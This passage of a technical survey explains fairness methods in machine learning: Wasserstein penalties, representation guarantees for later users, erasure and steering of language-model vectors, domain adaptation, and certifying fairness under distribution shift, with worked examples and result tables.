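The constant C is √2 · √((K − 1)² + (G − 1)²) for K labels and G groups. With two groups, it is 2 for two labels but about 38 for 28 labels. With 28 labels, the bound exceeds 0.71, the largest value the measure can take, even if only 2% of texts fall short of the margin. The theorem explains why the penalty should help but can't certify a particular classifier.

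As with any W1 penalty, shrinking Z_Y lowers I_W but raises L. The clamp limits only the critic's weights, so nothing in the objective prevents this shrinking.

### Results on tweets and biographies

Leteno and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. Moji contains tweets in Standard American English or African American English, and the task is to classify their sentiment as positive or negative. Bias in Bios contains short biographies, and the task is to predict each person's occupation from 28 options, with gender as S. For each label, they compute the gap between the two groups' recall, the share of examples with that label that the classifier gets right. Their fairness score is 100 minus the root mean square of these gaps in percentage points, so it measures equality of opportunity. Leakage is the accuracy of a new classifier that predicts S from the hidden layer.

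| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji leakage | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 75.2 | 91.4 | 86.9 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.5 |
| Adversaries, BERT retrained | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gated model with balanced training, BERT retrained | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
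| KL penalty, BERT retrained | 79.5 | 73.1 | not reported | 83.7 | 86.4 | not reported |
| Contrastive training for parity | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |

On Moji, the Wasserstein penalty raised fairness by 30 points, to the highest score of any method. Accuracy also rose by about 3 points, which can happen when the link between dialect and sentiment is weaker in the test tweets than in the training tweets. The KL penalty gave the highest accuracy but raised fairness much less. On Bios, the Wasserstein penalty raised fairness by 4 points with no change in accuracy, but the adversaries and the gated model were fairer, and the gated model was also more accurate.

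The comparison is uneven, because three of the rivals also retrained BERT and most of their figures come from earlier papers. Among the methods that left BERT fixed, the Wasserstein penalty had the best balance of accuracy and fairness on both datasets. In a more even test on Bios, Leteno and colleagues tuned several methods on the same embeddings from a newer language model. Without a penalty, accuracy was 85.5 and fairness 86.1. The Wasserstein penalty lost the least accuracy, with 85.2 for accuracy and 90.0 for fairness. The adversaries scored 84.8 and 90.3. The gated model with balanced training gained the most fairness, scoring 84.4 and 92.7.

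### A fair classifier that still leaks

The Wasserstein penalty hardly changed leakage. A newly trained classifier could still identify gender from the Bios hidden layer 96.5% of the time. The penalized model can still be fair, because its output layer uses only some of the information in Z_Y, and gender can remain in the rest.

Among the competing methods, leakage does not reliably predict fairness. The gated model takes S as an input, so its leakage is 100%, yet it is one of the fairest classifiers in the table. Contrastive training had the lowest leakage on both datasets, but on Bios it was slightly less fair than the unpenalized classifier. This version of contrastive training aims at parity, so a recall-based score may understate its fairness.

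Increasing the weight β reduces leakage on Bios, but not reliably on Moji:

| Weight β | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios leakage | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 75.2 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 71.4 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 70.1 | 92.7 | 82.5 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 94.7 | 83.0 |

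On Bios, reducing leakage to 77.7% lowers accuracy and fairness by about a point each. On Moji, accuracy falls by 7 points and leakage never drops below 81%. Leakage of 77.7% is still high for anyone who reuses the representation. If the groups are of equal size, a later model that outputs the guessed gender has a parity gap of 2 × 0.777 − 1 = 0.55. At 96.5% leakage, the gap is 0.93.

A developer who will use only this classifier can accept that leakage, but a data producer who plans to release Z cannot, because the recall gaps of one classifier don't limit the gaps of later models that use the same vectors.

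### Guarantees for later users

Luo and colleagues start from the later users. The producer chooses a limit ε on the parity gap and a confidence level, and the procedure returns either an encoder or no solution:

1. Hold back a tenth of the training data.
2. On the rest, train a variational encoder together with an adversary that guesses S. Require an upper confidence bound on the adversary's parity gap to stay below ε. Inflate this bound, by default by a factor of 2, because the encoder can overfit the data it trains on.
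3. Train an adversary on the finished encoder and compute the bound again on the held-back people.
4. Release the encoder if the bound is at most ε. Otherwise return no solution, and do not test a second candidate on the same people, because after enough attempts one would pass by luck.

Luo and colleagues ran this procedure 20 times per setting on the Adult data, health insurance records and California income data, aiming for 90% confidence. It returned a solution in at least 90% of runs and kept the gap within the limit in at least 90% of runs, including when the later task was to predict S. Several competing adversarial and information-based methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

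Strict limits can leave little useful information in Z. With ε = 0.035 and 99% confidence on Adult, the procedure found no solution when the inflation factor was 1.5 or less. With a factor of 2 it always found one, but the income predictions had an AUC of 0.59, and with a factor of 2.25 or more the AUC was 0.50. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

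The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, and a network that predicts S accurately may not be one. Suppose two thirds of the people are men, and Z splits everyone into two parts. The first part has a third of the people and is 80% men, and the second has the rest and is 60% men. The most accurate guess is "man" for everybody, which gives a parity gap of zero. Guessing "man" only for the first part labels 40% of men and 20% of women as men, a gap of 0.2. Giving men and women equal total weight when training the adversary avoids this error. Measuring leakage by plain accuracy can miss the same gap.

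Shi and colleagues replace the critic with distance covariance, which they compute from the distances between people in a batch. For two groups, distance covariance is positive when people from different groups lie further apart on average than people from the same group. In the running example, the average distance is 0.24 between groups and 0.18 within them. They add this penalty to the prediction loss, along with a term that rewards dependence between Z and the label. In their experiments, they compare the groups within each label, which targets equalized odds.

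They then froze the encoder and replaced its classifier with a new one trained without a fairness penalty. The table gives the root mean square gap in recall, in percentage points.

| Data | No penalty | Original classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moji | 39.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Bias in Bios | 15.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Celebrity photos, wavy hair | 29.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Most of the improvement survived, and accuracy changed by at most 0.65 points. This is good evidence for someone who will retrain the classifier for the same task, but little evidence about a different task, because the new classifier predicted the same label and was not trained to predict S. Rare labels also get little protection, since the penalty weights each label by the fourth power of its frequency. A label that covers 90% of people gets 6,561 times the weight of one that covers 10%.

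### Choosing the settings in order

The first choice is which layer to penalize, because changing it means tuning everything else again. Leteno and colleagues found that the last hidden layer worked best. On Moji it gave a fairness score of 91.4, compared with 80.8 for the first hidden layer and 70.2 for the output layer. On Bios the differences were smaller, with scores of 89.0, 86.7 and 87.5 respectively. The output layer did have the lowest leakage, 64.5% on Moji. On Bios, Shi and colleagues compared a penalty on the representation with one of the same weight on the outputs. The output penalty narrowed the recall gap from 9.0 to 5.1 points, but accuracy fell from 77.9% to 64.8%.

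The choice of variable from the frozen network also matters. When Leteno and colleagues replaced Z_S with the predicted group, fairness on Moji fell to 65.0, hardly better than with no penalty. This may be because distances between group labels are small and fixed, so the measure levels off.

The penalty weight β should depend on the purpose. For a single classifier, β = 1 gave the best balance on both datasets. To reduce leakage, the developer has to set β much higher and monitor accuracy as well as leakage, because on Moji accuracy fell with little reduction in leakage.

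The critic's clamp interacts with the penalty weight β. Leteno and colleagues' critic has one hidden layer of 512 units. If Z_Y and Z_S have 300 coordinates each, a clamp of 0.01 allows a slope of at most 512 × 0.01 × 0.01 × √600 ≈ 1.25, close to the maximum slope of 1 that W1 requires. Because the clamp applies to two layers of weights, raising it tenfold multiplies the largest possible difference between the critic's outputs by 100, which has the same effect as raising β a hundredfold. Along any single coordinate the slope can't exceed about 0.05, so a group difference confined to one coordinate has little effect on the penalty. Leteno and colleagues also tried newer ways of limiting the slope, and all of them performed worse. The critic also needs enough updates. They trained it on 20 batches for every 5 of the classifier's on Bios, and on 5 for every 5 on Moji.

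The stopping rule can discard a useful classifier. Leteno and colleagues kept the version of each classifier closest to a point combining the best accuracy and the best fairness. With β = 0.1 on Moji, this rule selected a classifier with 50.4% accuracy and a fairness of 99.5, because an untrained classifier treats both groups equally badly. The same run had produced one with 73% accuracy and a fairness of 68.5.

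Which of them ranks better depends on the choice of ideal point. If it combines the best values from that run, 73 and 99.5, the untrained classifier is 22.6 away and the trained one 31.0. If it combines the best values across all the methods, 79.5 and 91.4, the distances are 30.2 for the untrained classifier and 23.8 for the trained one. Shi and colleagues use a safer rule. Among the versions that keep at least 95% of the unpenalized model's accuracy, they choose the one with the smallest gaps. On Moji, this sets a minimum accuracy of 68.7%, which rules out the untrained classifier.

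## Editing the representations of a trained language model

Many classifiers run on vectors from a language model that somebody else trained. These vectors encode the gender of the person a text describes, or the dialect of its writer, and retraining the language model to remove this information is usually too expensive. A developer can instead use a sample of texts with group labels to fit a small function that edits each vector before it reaches the classifier.

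Most of these functions are affine, like the maps that Xu and Strohmer apply to training data, so fitting one takes only the groups' means and covariances.

### The transport map between two normal distributions

Suppose group A's vectors follow a normal distribution with mean m_A and covariance matrix Σ_A, and group B's follow one with mean m_B and covariance matrix Σ_B. The map from A to B with the smallest average squared movement is

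T(x) = m_B + M · (x − m_A)

M = Σ_A^(−½) · (Σ_A^(½) · Σ_B · Σ_A^(½))^(½) · Σ_A^(−½)

M is the only symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that turns the covariance Σ_A into Σ_B, so that M · Σ_A · M = Σ_B.

For single numbers, M is σ_B/σ_A. In Feldman and colleagues' invented test scores, mapping the men's distribution onto the women's uses M = 100/50 = 2. A man who scored 500 is 100 above the men's average, so his score becomes 550 + 2 × 100 = 750, where 550 is the women's average.

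The map can also change how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, but their correlation is 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. Repairing one coordinate at a time would change nothing. T divides by three the component of A's vectors along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, and triples the component along the other diagonal. Reversing the sign of one coordinate would also turn 0.8 into −0.8, but the average squared movement would be 4, compared with 1.6 for T.

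If the covariances are equal, M drops out and T adds m_B − m_A to every vector. Engineers who steer language models often add such a difference of means. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shift is the transport map between two normal distributions only when their covariances are the same.

### Moving one group or erasing the difference

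In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) move only one group's vectors, for example mapping those of men's biographies onto those of women's. They prove that the plain shift is the smallest affine change that makes the groups' means equal. The smallest one that also makes the covariances equal has the same formula as T, even if the vectors are not normally distributed, but in that case the two distributions can still differ in shape.

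Linear erasure instead applies one rule to everyone. The best-known method is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023). It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that covaries with the group, and undoes the rescaling. On a single column of test scores, one affine rule can equalize two groups' averages only by giving everyone the same score, which would make the scores useless. But with two groups and hundreds of coordinates, least-squares concept erasure removes only one direction.

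*LEACE* proves that linear models predict the group no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the groups have equal means. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every vector with its group's mean cannot increase a linear model's loss, and if the means are equal, the replaced vectors carry no information about the group. The guarantee does not cover rules that apply a cut-off to a linear score. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the means are already equal, so linear erasure changes nothing, and a rule that accepts everyone whose coordinates add up to more than 1 still accepts 30% of A and 6% of B.

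Unlike erasure, moving one group's representations requires knowing which group a new text belongs to. Singh and colleagues predict the group with a small network that identifies gender correctly 96.8% of the time.

They tested the edits on Bias in Bios, training a new profession classifier after each edit. The table gives the root mean square gap in recall between men and women, in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

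| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5, 79.9% | 16.8, 67.6% | 14.3, 78.6% |
| Linear erasure | 13.7, 79.7% | 9.3, 67.0% | 13.3, 79.5% |
| Matching means | 14.1, 79.7% | 9.4, 67.0% | 13.9, 79.7% |
| Matching means and covariances | 9.3, 78.5% | 7.0, 66.0% | 8.5, 78.3% |

Matching covariances narrowed the gap most and reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points. It also broke up the gender clusters. Afterward, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors shared its gender, as expected by chance.

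To test the edit on dialect, Singh and colleagues built sets of tweets in which African American English was linked to positive sentiment to different degrees. Before the edit, the gap in recall between dialects grew as the link got stronger, but afterward it no longer depended on the link. With no link, the edit lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the African American English tweets were positive, accuracy after the edit was only 63.5%.

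### Erasure within each label

Linear erasure equalizes the groups' means over the whole population, whereas a recall gap compares people who share a label. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equalizing the overall means conflicts with closing the recall gap. Suppose 30% of group A and 50% of group B have the favorable label, and in both groups a linear score averages m₁ among people with that label and m₀ among the rest. The groups' overall averages then differ by 0.2 × (m₁ − m₀). Equalizing these as well forces m₁ = m₀, so the score no longer distinguishes, on average, people with the favorable label from those without it.

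The conflict may be one reason why linear erasure did so little to reduce the recall gaps on BERT and Llama 2, though He and colleagues' evidence comes from images. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photos and four image models, the sensitive attribute remained detectable among people with the same task label after linear erasure. They propose a version of erasure that equalizes the group means within each label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary erasure.

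### Steering to exact fairness

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, aim for a different target. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier for it is exactly fair, however costly each kind of mistake is, and they look for the ideal distribution closest to the data in KL divergence. Their theory assumes that vectors are normal, or log-normal, within each combination of group and label. For single numbers, a distribution is ideal for equality of opportunity if the groups agree on three things:

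- the distance between the two labels' averages, in standard deviations
- the ratio of the two labels' standard deviations
- the share of people with the favorable label

The two groups' scores can stay far apart. Suppose half of each group repays. Women who repay have an average score of 650 and women who don't average 450, with a standard deviation of 100. Men average 450 and 350, with a standard deviation of 50. The best classifier uses a cut-off of 550 for women and 400 for men, and accepts 84% of those who repay in each group. This works only if the classifier is allowed to use each borrower's group. A common cut-off of 500 would accept 93% of the women who repay and 16% of the men who do.

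The simplest edit changes only the disadvantaged group, which makes the search a convex problem. Sharma and colleagues also bound the recall gap that results from applying the ideal distribution's best classifier to the original data. The gap is at most √(8 · KL), so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a KL divergence of 0.00125 nats or less, and the bound is useful only when the data are already nearly ideal.

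On Llama 2 vectors of Bias in Bios, the edit narrowed the recall gap in every profession, with accuracy between 77% and 79%. In many professions it did at least as well as covariance matching and linear erasure. The theory doesn't fully cover this case, because the third condition fails when men and women work in different professions.

Sharma and colleagues also steered Llama 3 8B toward writing joyful film reviews, with comedy and horror as the two groups and GPT-4 scoring how joyful the reviews were. A moderate correction to the steering vector for horror made the horror reviews more joyful, but a large one weakened the effect. The test shows that steering can work better on some kinds of text than on others, but film genres are a weak stand-in for groups of people.

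### Nonlinear erasure

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace the affine map with two small networks. An encoder turns a vector x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the group label. Training minimizes

average of |x − decoder(z, S)|² + λ · HSIC(z, S)

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a kernel measure of dependence that is zero only when the code z and the group S are independent. Because the decoder receives the group separately, the encoder can remove group information from the code without harming the reconstruction. The code is the erased representation, and decoding a man's code with the label "woman" gives a steered vector.

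Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is exactly independent of S, no other function of x that is independent of S keeps more information about x. The proof assumes everything else in the vector is independent of the group. In a simulation that broke this assumption, erasure still worked, but the code lost more and more of the content tied to the group.

They tested the method on frozen vectors from four models, training new networks to recover gender and profession from the code. The main baseline was Obliviator, a kernel-based eraser from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), which can also use profession labels. The table compares profession accuracy at about the same gender accuracy. Always guessing "man" would give a gender accuracy of 53.7%.

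| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Erasure still reduces task accuracy. Unedited vectors give a profession accuracy of 80.5% on BERT and 84.8% on DeepSeek. On tweets, with dialect as the sensitive attribute and a parity gap of about 0.03, sentiment accuracy was roughly 69% on BERT vectors, compared with 60% for Obliviator without task labels and 67% with them.

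Simai and colleagues then tested whether other kinds of classifier could recover protected attributes from the BERT codes. The best one recovered gender 56.8% of the time on the biographies. On a set of tweets split evenly between dialects, a nearest-neighbor classifier recovered the dialect 57.3% of the time. A later model that output the predicted dialect would have a parity gap of about 0.15, so the code does not guarantee a small parity gap for every later model.

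Permutation tests confirm that some dependence between the code and the dialect remains. On 20 samples of 1,000 tweets each, the test never rejected independence. With samples of 5,000, it rejected independence 13 times out of 20 on one tweet dataset and 10 times out of 20 on the other, compared with about one rejection expected by chance.

The steering experiments by Simai and colleagues also qualify the earlier results for covariance matching. Singh and colleagues trained the profession classifier after the edit, whereas Simai and colleagues trained it beforehand and froze it, as a company with a deployed classifier would have to. On BERT, the recall gap was 15.4 points with covariance matching, 10.9 with mean matching and 10.5 with the autoencoder. Covariance matching also had the lowest accuracy, 74.0% against 78.2% for both others. The gaps ranked the same way on DeepSeek and Llama,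 which suggests that changing the covariances moves vectors into regions where an existing classifier has learned different rules.

### Clusters, switches and missing labels

A single shift moves every vector in a group by the same amount. Abdullaev and colleagues sort the source and target vectors into clusters, use the Sinkhorn iteration to match the clusters, and move each vector by a weighted average of the shifts for nearby clusters. If the source has two equal-sized clusters at 0 and 10, and the target has two at 1 and 8, a single shift of −0.5 leaves both source clusters 1.5 away from their targets, while separate shifts of 1 and −2 match them exactly.

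The tests of the method covered jailbreaking, toxicity and image style. It could backfire if used on demographic groups. Suppose 80% of the men's biographies describe surgeons and 20% nurses, and the women's shares are the reverse. A transport plan that matches all the men's biographies to all the women's then has to move 60% of the men's biographies from the surgeon cluster to the nurse cluster. Matching only people with the same profession would avoid this, but the profession is what the classifier has to predict.

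In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) derive the smallest affine edit that replaces one concept with another. They show that subtracting a vector's component along the steering direction is the same as linear erasure when the vectors' coordinates have mean zero, equal variances and no correlation with one another. A full switch moves each vector twice as far as erasure does, which reverses the vectors' covariance with the concept. For a single score, that reflects everyone around the overall average. If the test-score groups are the same size, a woman with 750 would get 200, and everyone's rank within their group would be reversed, whereas transport keeps the ranks. The experiments test control over language and image models, so they don't support using a switch to treat groups fairly.

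Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, test for bias when the developer has no group labels. Their models predict whether answers on the Stack Exchange forums are helpful. The researchers remove the directions in the answer vectors that covary most with the writers' descriptions of themselves. In some settings this left smaller gaps between groups than erasure with labels did, though it could lower accuracy.

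The approach depends on the self-descriptions being a good proxy for the group. By the paper's bound, if the descriptions have a correlation of 0.8 with both the answer vectors and the group, the answer vectors' correlation with the group is at least 0.28, provided the directions line up. If both correlations are 0.7, the bound falls to zero.

### Recovering the group after an edit

After an affine edit hides the group from linear models, nonlinear models may still be able to detect it. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign identifies the group 80% of the time. The hidden layers of trained classifiers leak group information in the same way.

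Simai and colleagues tested whether gender could still be recovered from Llama 2 vectors after steering them toward the other gender. A new nonlinear classifier recovered the original gender from 78.1% of the unedited vectors, 93.8% after mean matching and 89.1% after covariance matching. Steering may have made gender easier to recover because it moves the vectors for men and women in different directions, which can reveal the original gender. The autoencoder reduced the figure to 63.3%, but profession accuracy fell from 56.2% to 49.5%.

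Anyone who knows an invertible map can undo it. In a test on toxic prompts with Qwen2.5 7B, a new classifier recognized toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before the edit and 71.3% after covariance matching. When Simai and colleagues reversed the map, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Replacing the vectors with the autoencoder's output reduced accuracy to 77.1%, and that edit had no inverse to apply.

### From hidden vectors to generated text

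When a model generates text, it computes a new vector for every word, and its later layers also use the vectors of earlier words. Simai and colleagues edit only the final layer, because later layers' attention to unedited words partly undoes an edit made in an earlier layer.

Replacing every vector with the autoencoder's output raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model, from 3.4 to 2,807 because errors built up. The method therefore keeps the original vector and adds only the difference between the decodings for the two labels. The text stays fluent, but the erasure guarantee no longer holds because the original vector remains. With Qwen2.5, a moderate edit lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074. A strong edit lowered it to 0.018 but doubled the perplexity.

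Singh and colleagues saw a similar limit with GPT-2. Mean matching reduced the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 16% and covariance matching reduced it to 9%, while a method that uses additional trained models reduced it to 2%. They suspect that the map fits poorly because they estimated it from the last words of complete sentences and applied it at every word.

Toxicity also differs from unfairness between groups. After a moderate edit, Llama 2's continuations of biographies contained none of the gendered words that Simai and colleagues counted for the original gender. But a model can avoid those words and still describe men and women differently, for example by giving them different achievements. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", because the sensitive attribute can be entangled with content that the task needs.

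## Carrying fairness over to another population: domain adaptation

A lender that opens in a new region will score people who differ from those in its records. Its model may make more mistakes there, and it may no longer treat the groups equally, even if it did in the original region. The lender often can't check, because nobody in the new region has repaid or defaulted yet.

Domain adaptation deals with the mistakes a model makes when it is trained on one population, the source, and used on another, the target. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues call the problem unsupervised domain adaptation when the source has labels and the target has only inputs.

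### Moving the source or matching the vectors

In the two-hospital example, scanner readings are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at the source and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at the target. In each hospital, only the patient with the highest reading is sick. A model trained at the source flags readings of 0.5 or more, so at the target it wrongly flags the healthy patient with a reading of 0.6.

Courty, Flamary and Tuia published a transport method for this problem in 2014. It moves the labeled source points onto the target:

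1. Compute a plan from the source inputs to the target inputs with the Sinkhorn iteration. Add a penalty when source points with different labels send mass to the same target point.
2. Move each source point to the average of its destinations and keep its label.
3. Train a classifier on the moved points and use it in the target population.

In the example, the readings move up by 0.2, which puts the "sick" label at 0.8. A classifier trained on the moved points flags readings above 0.7 and makes no mistakes in the target domain.

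Moving raw inputs works only if distances between them mean something, which is rarely true of texts or images. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018) train an encoder instead and minimize

prediction loss on the source + η · W1(Z_source, Z_target)

A critic estimates the W1 distance during training. The penalty has the same form as one that compares two groups, but it compares two datasets instead. It uses only the inputs, so it needs no target labels.

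### A bound on the target error

W1 is worth making small because it appears in a bound on the error in the target population. Let h be a model that outputs a score between 0 and 1 and changes by at most K per unit of distance, and let its error be the average of |h − Y|. Let h* be the model of this kind with the smallest sum of source and target errors, and call that sum λ.

1. The target error of h is at most the average of |h − h*| over the target plus the target error of h*.
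2. The function |h − h*| changes by at most 2K per unit, so its averages over the source and the target differ by at most 2K · W1.
3. Over the source, the average of |h − h*| is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives

target error ≤ source error + 2K · W1(source, target) + λ

Training the encoder reduces the first two terms, but the bound is loose. A score that rises from 0 to 1 between readings 0.2 apart has K = 5, and with W1 = 0.2 the middle term is 2, although no error can exceed 1. If an encoder reduced W1 to 0.01 at the same K, the term would be 0.1.

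Nobody can measure λ without target labels, and training the encoder can make it larger.

### When label rates differ

Suppose the two hospitals have identical scanners, which give a reading of 0.2 for healthy patients and 0.6 for sick ones. A third of the source patients are sick, compared with two thirds of the target patients. The source model already classifies every target patient correctly.

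Adaptation ruins it because moving the source onto the target requires a third of the mass, all labelled "healthy", to go from 0.2 to 0.6. Half of the training points at 0.6 are then labelled "healthy". The label penalty can't prevent this because the source has too few sick patients to fill the target's share.

Matching vectors fails in the same way. If Z has the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier flags the same share of patients in each, so its source and target errors add up to at least 1/3. This is Zhao and Gordon's accuracy limit for fair classifiers, with populations instead of groups:

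source error + target error ≥ |difference in label rates| − TV(Z_source, Z_target)

Zhao, Gordon and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for domain adaptation in 2019. In the upper bound, W1 falls to zero while λ rises to at least 1/3.

Domain adaptation can also fail when the label rates are equal. Suppose half the patients are sick in each hospital. An encoder could send the source's sick patients and the target's healthy patients to one point, and everyone else to another. The source error and the W1 distance between the encoded populations would both be zero, but every diagnosis at the target would be wrong.

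### Learning the sensitive attribute from another dataset

S can also be the missing label. Leteno and colleagues penalize a classifier for depending on a second network's prediction of the writer's or subject's group, and that network has to learn from texts with group labels. For the biographies, they tried learning gender from other datasets, including 8,640 template sentences written for testing sentiment analysis and 2,700 generated descriptions of people.

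Both worked without adaptation. To make the task harder, they deleted a list of gendered words from the descriptions, then trained with a W1 term between the last hidden vectors of the two datasets, varying its weight η. The figures below are averages over five runs, and the fairness score is the recall-based one from the earlier experiments.

| Data for the gender predictor | Gender accuracy on biographies | Final classifier's accuracy | Final classifier's fairness |
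|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fairness penalty) | – | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| 1% of the biographies | 99.0 | 82.4 | 89.0 |
| Template sentences | 98.1 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| Generated descriptions | 98.4 | 82.4 | 88.9 |
| Descriptions without gendered words | 75.3 | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| The same, adapted with η = 0.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 87.4 |
| The same, adapted with η = 1 | 98.0 | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| The same, adapted with η = 2 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 87.2 |

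Without adaptation, gender accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across runs, so some runs did well by luck. With η = 1, the standard deviation was 0.24 points. Final fairness rose from 86.8 to 88.7, close to the 89.0 reached with real gender labels. Raising gender accuracy from 75% to 96% added about half a point of fairness, while raising it from 96% to 98% added more than a point.

The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. Leteno and colleagues seem to have decided when to stop training based on accuracy on the biographies, which requires the labels that are supposed to be missing. The choice of η also matters, and a developer without gender labels would have no direct way to tell that η = 1 was better than η = 2. They did not test the method on the tweets, because datasets with dialect labels are scarce.

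They explain the results by extending their earlier bound, in which Ŝ is the predicted group, to a predictor trained on another dataset:

I_W(Ŷ, S) ≤ I_W(Ŷ, Ŝ) + 2√2 · (source error + ½d + λ)

The quantity in parentheses is an upper limit on how often the predictor gets S wrong in the target. The term ½d is the largest difference between the two datasets in how often two predictors of the same type disagree, and λ is again the combined error of the best single predictor.

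For two groups, I_W(Ŷ, S) can't exceed 0.71. If the bound uses the measured target error, an accuracy of 75.3% allows an excess of 0.70, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. At 98.0% accuracy, the excess is at most 0.06. A developer who has to rely on the source error gets a much weaker guarantee, since the adapted predictor was only 81.3% accurate on the descriptions without gendered words, which alone allows an excess of 0.53. The bound also concerns parity, while the fairness score measures recall.

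The theorem assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs differ between the datasets but the probability of each group given the input does not:

P_source(X) ≠ P_target(X), but P_source(S | X) = P_target(S | X)

When this holds, the same rule can be the best one for both datasets, so λ can be small. The condition fails if, for example, the generated descriptions use "gentle" almost only for women and real biographies use it for both. Each group must also make up a similar share of both datasets. If 90% of the source texts described women and only half of the target texts did, an encoder that matched the vectors exactly would force the source and target error rates to add up to at least 0.4.

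When the owner of the target data can get group labels for even a small sample, doing so is safer. The 1% sample of biographies, about 2,570 texts, gave the best predictor.

### Certifying a model within a radius

A lender that already has a fair model may ask whether it will stay fair elsewhere. The answer depends on what changes, and the joint distribution splits into three parts:

P(X, S, Y) = P(S) · P(Y | S) · P(X | S, Y)

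These are the group shares, the base rates, and the inputs of people with a given group and label.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, deal with changes in the inputs. They compute the largest fairness gap over every population within a Wasserstein distance δ of the sample:

worst gap = max over Q with W_q(Q, sample) ≤ δ of |P_Q(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P_Q(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)|

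The method also handles equality of opportunity and equalized odds. As in Si and colleagues' test, changing a person's group or label has infinite transport cost, so only inputs can move. Their test moves people across the decision boundary to close the gap, whereas this method does so to widen it.

If no individual may move further than δ (the case q = ∞), the answer is a count of people near the boundary. The largest possible lead for B is

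B's current lead + share of B refused within δ of the boundary + share of A accepted within δ of it

In the running example, with a cut-off of 0.5, B's acceptance rate exceeds A's by 1/3. With δ = 0.15, B's applicant at 0.4 can move above the cut-off and A's applicant at 0.6 can move below it. The lender then accepts everyone in B and nobody in A, so the gap grows to 1.

For q = 2 only the average squared movement is limited, and the method spends this budget greedily:

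1. Find everyone whose decision would widen the gap if it flipped, and compute each person's distance to the boundary.
2. Divide the amount each flip adds to the gap by the squared distance.
3. Flip people in order of this ratio until the budget runs out, with a fraction of a flip at the end.

With six applicants and δ = 0.01, the total budget is 6 × 0.0001 = 0.0006. Each useful flip uses 0.1² = 0.01, so the budget allows 6% of a flip and the gap rises from 0.333 to 0.353. The sorting is fast, but finding distances to the boundary of a nonlinear classifier is slow because it takes an iterative search for each person.

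Larger populations have many people near the boundary, so small radii matter more. Suppose two equal groups have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the cut-off in the middle. Moving everyone within t of the cut-off across it, upward in one group and downward in the other, adds 2t to the gap and requires a mean squared movement of t³/3. Setting this equal to δ², where δ is the radius, gives t = (3δ²)^(1/3). A radius of 0.01 therefore adds 0.13 to the gap, and a radius of 0.001 adds 0.03. If one group is only a tenth of the population, a radius of 0.01 adds 0.17, because each flip changes a small group's rate more. A lender who wants to certify a gap of at most 0.05 can therefore tolerate only tiny shifts, unless few applicants score near the cut-off.

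Choosing δ is hard. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if δ exceeds α/√N and N is large enough, then with a chosen probability the worst gap around the sample is at least the true gap in the population it came from, for all classifiers in the family at once. The constant α depends on the complexity of the classifier and on features of the data that an auditor doesn't know, so the theorem shows how fast δ can shrink as N grows but doesn't give a usable value.

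The radius must be larger to cover a shifted population as well. One proposal is δ + α/√N, but the inequality proved for this radius limits how much the sample can overstate the worst gap, when a limit on how much it can understate the gap is needed. By the triangle inequality, a safe radius is the size of the expected shift plus the distance between the sample and its population. This second distance is sampling error, which shrinks slowly when there are many features.

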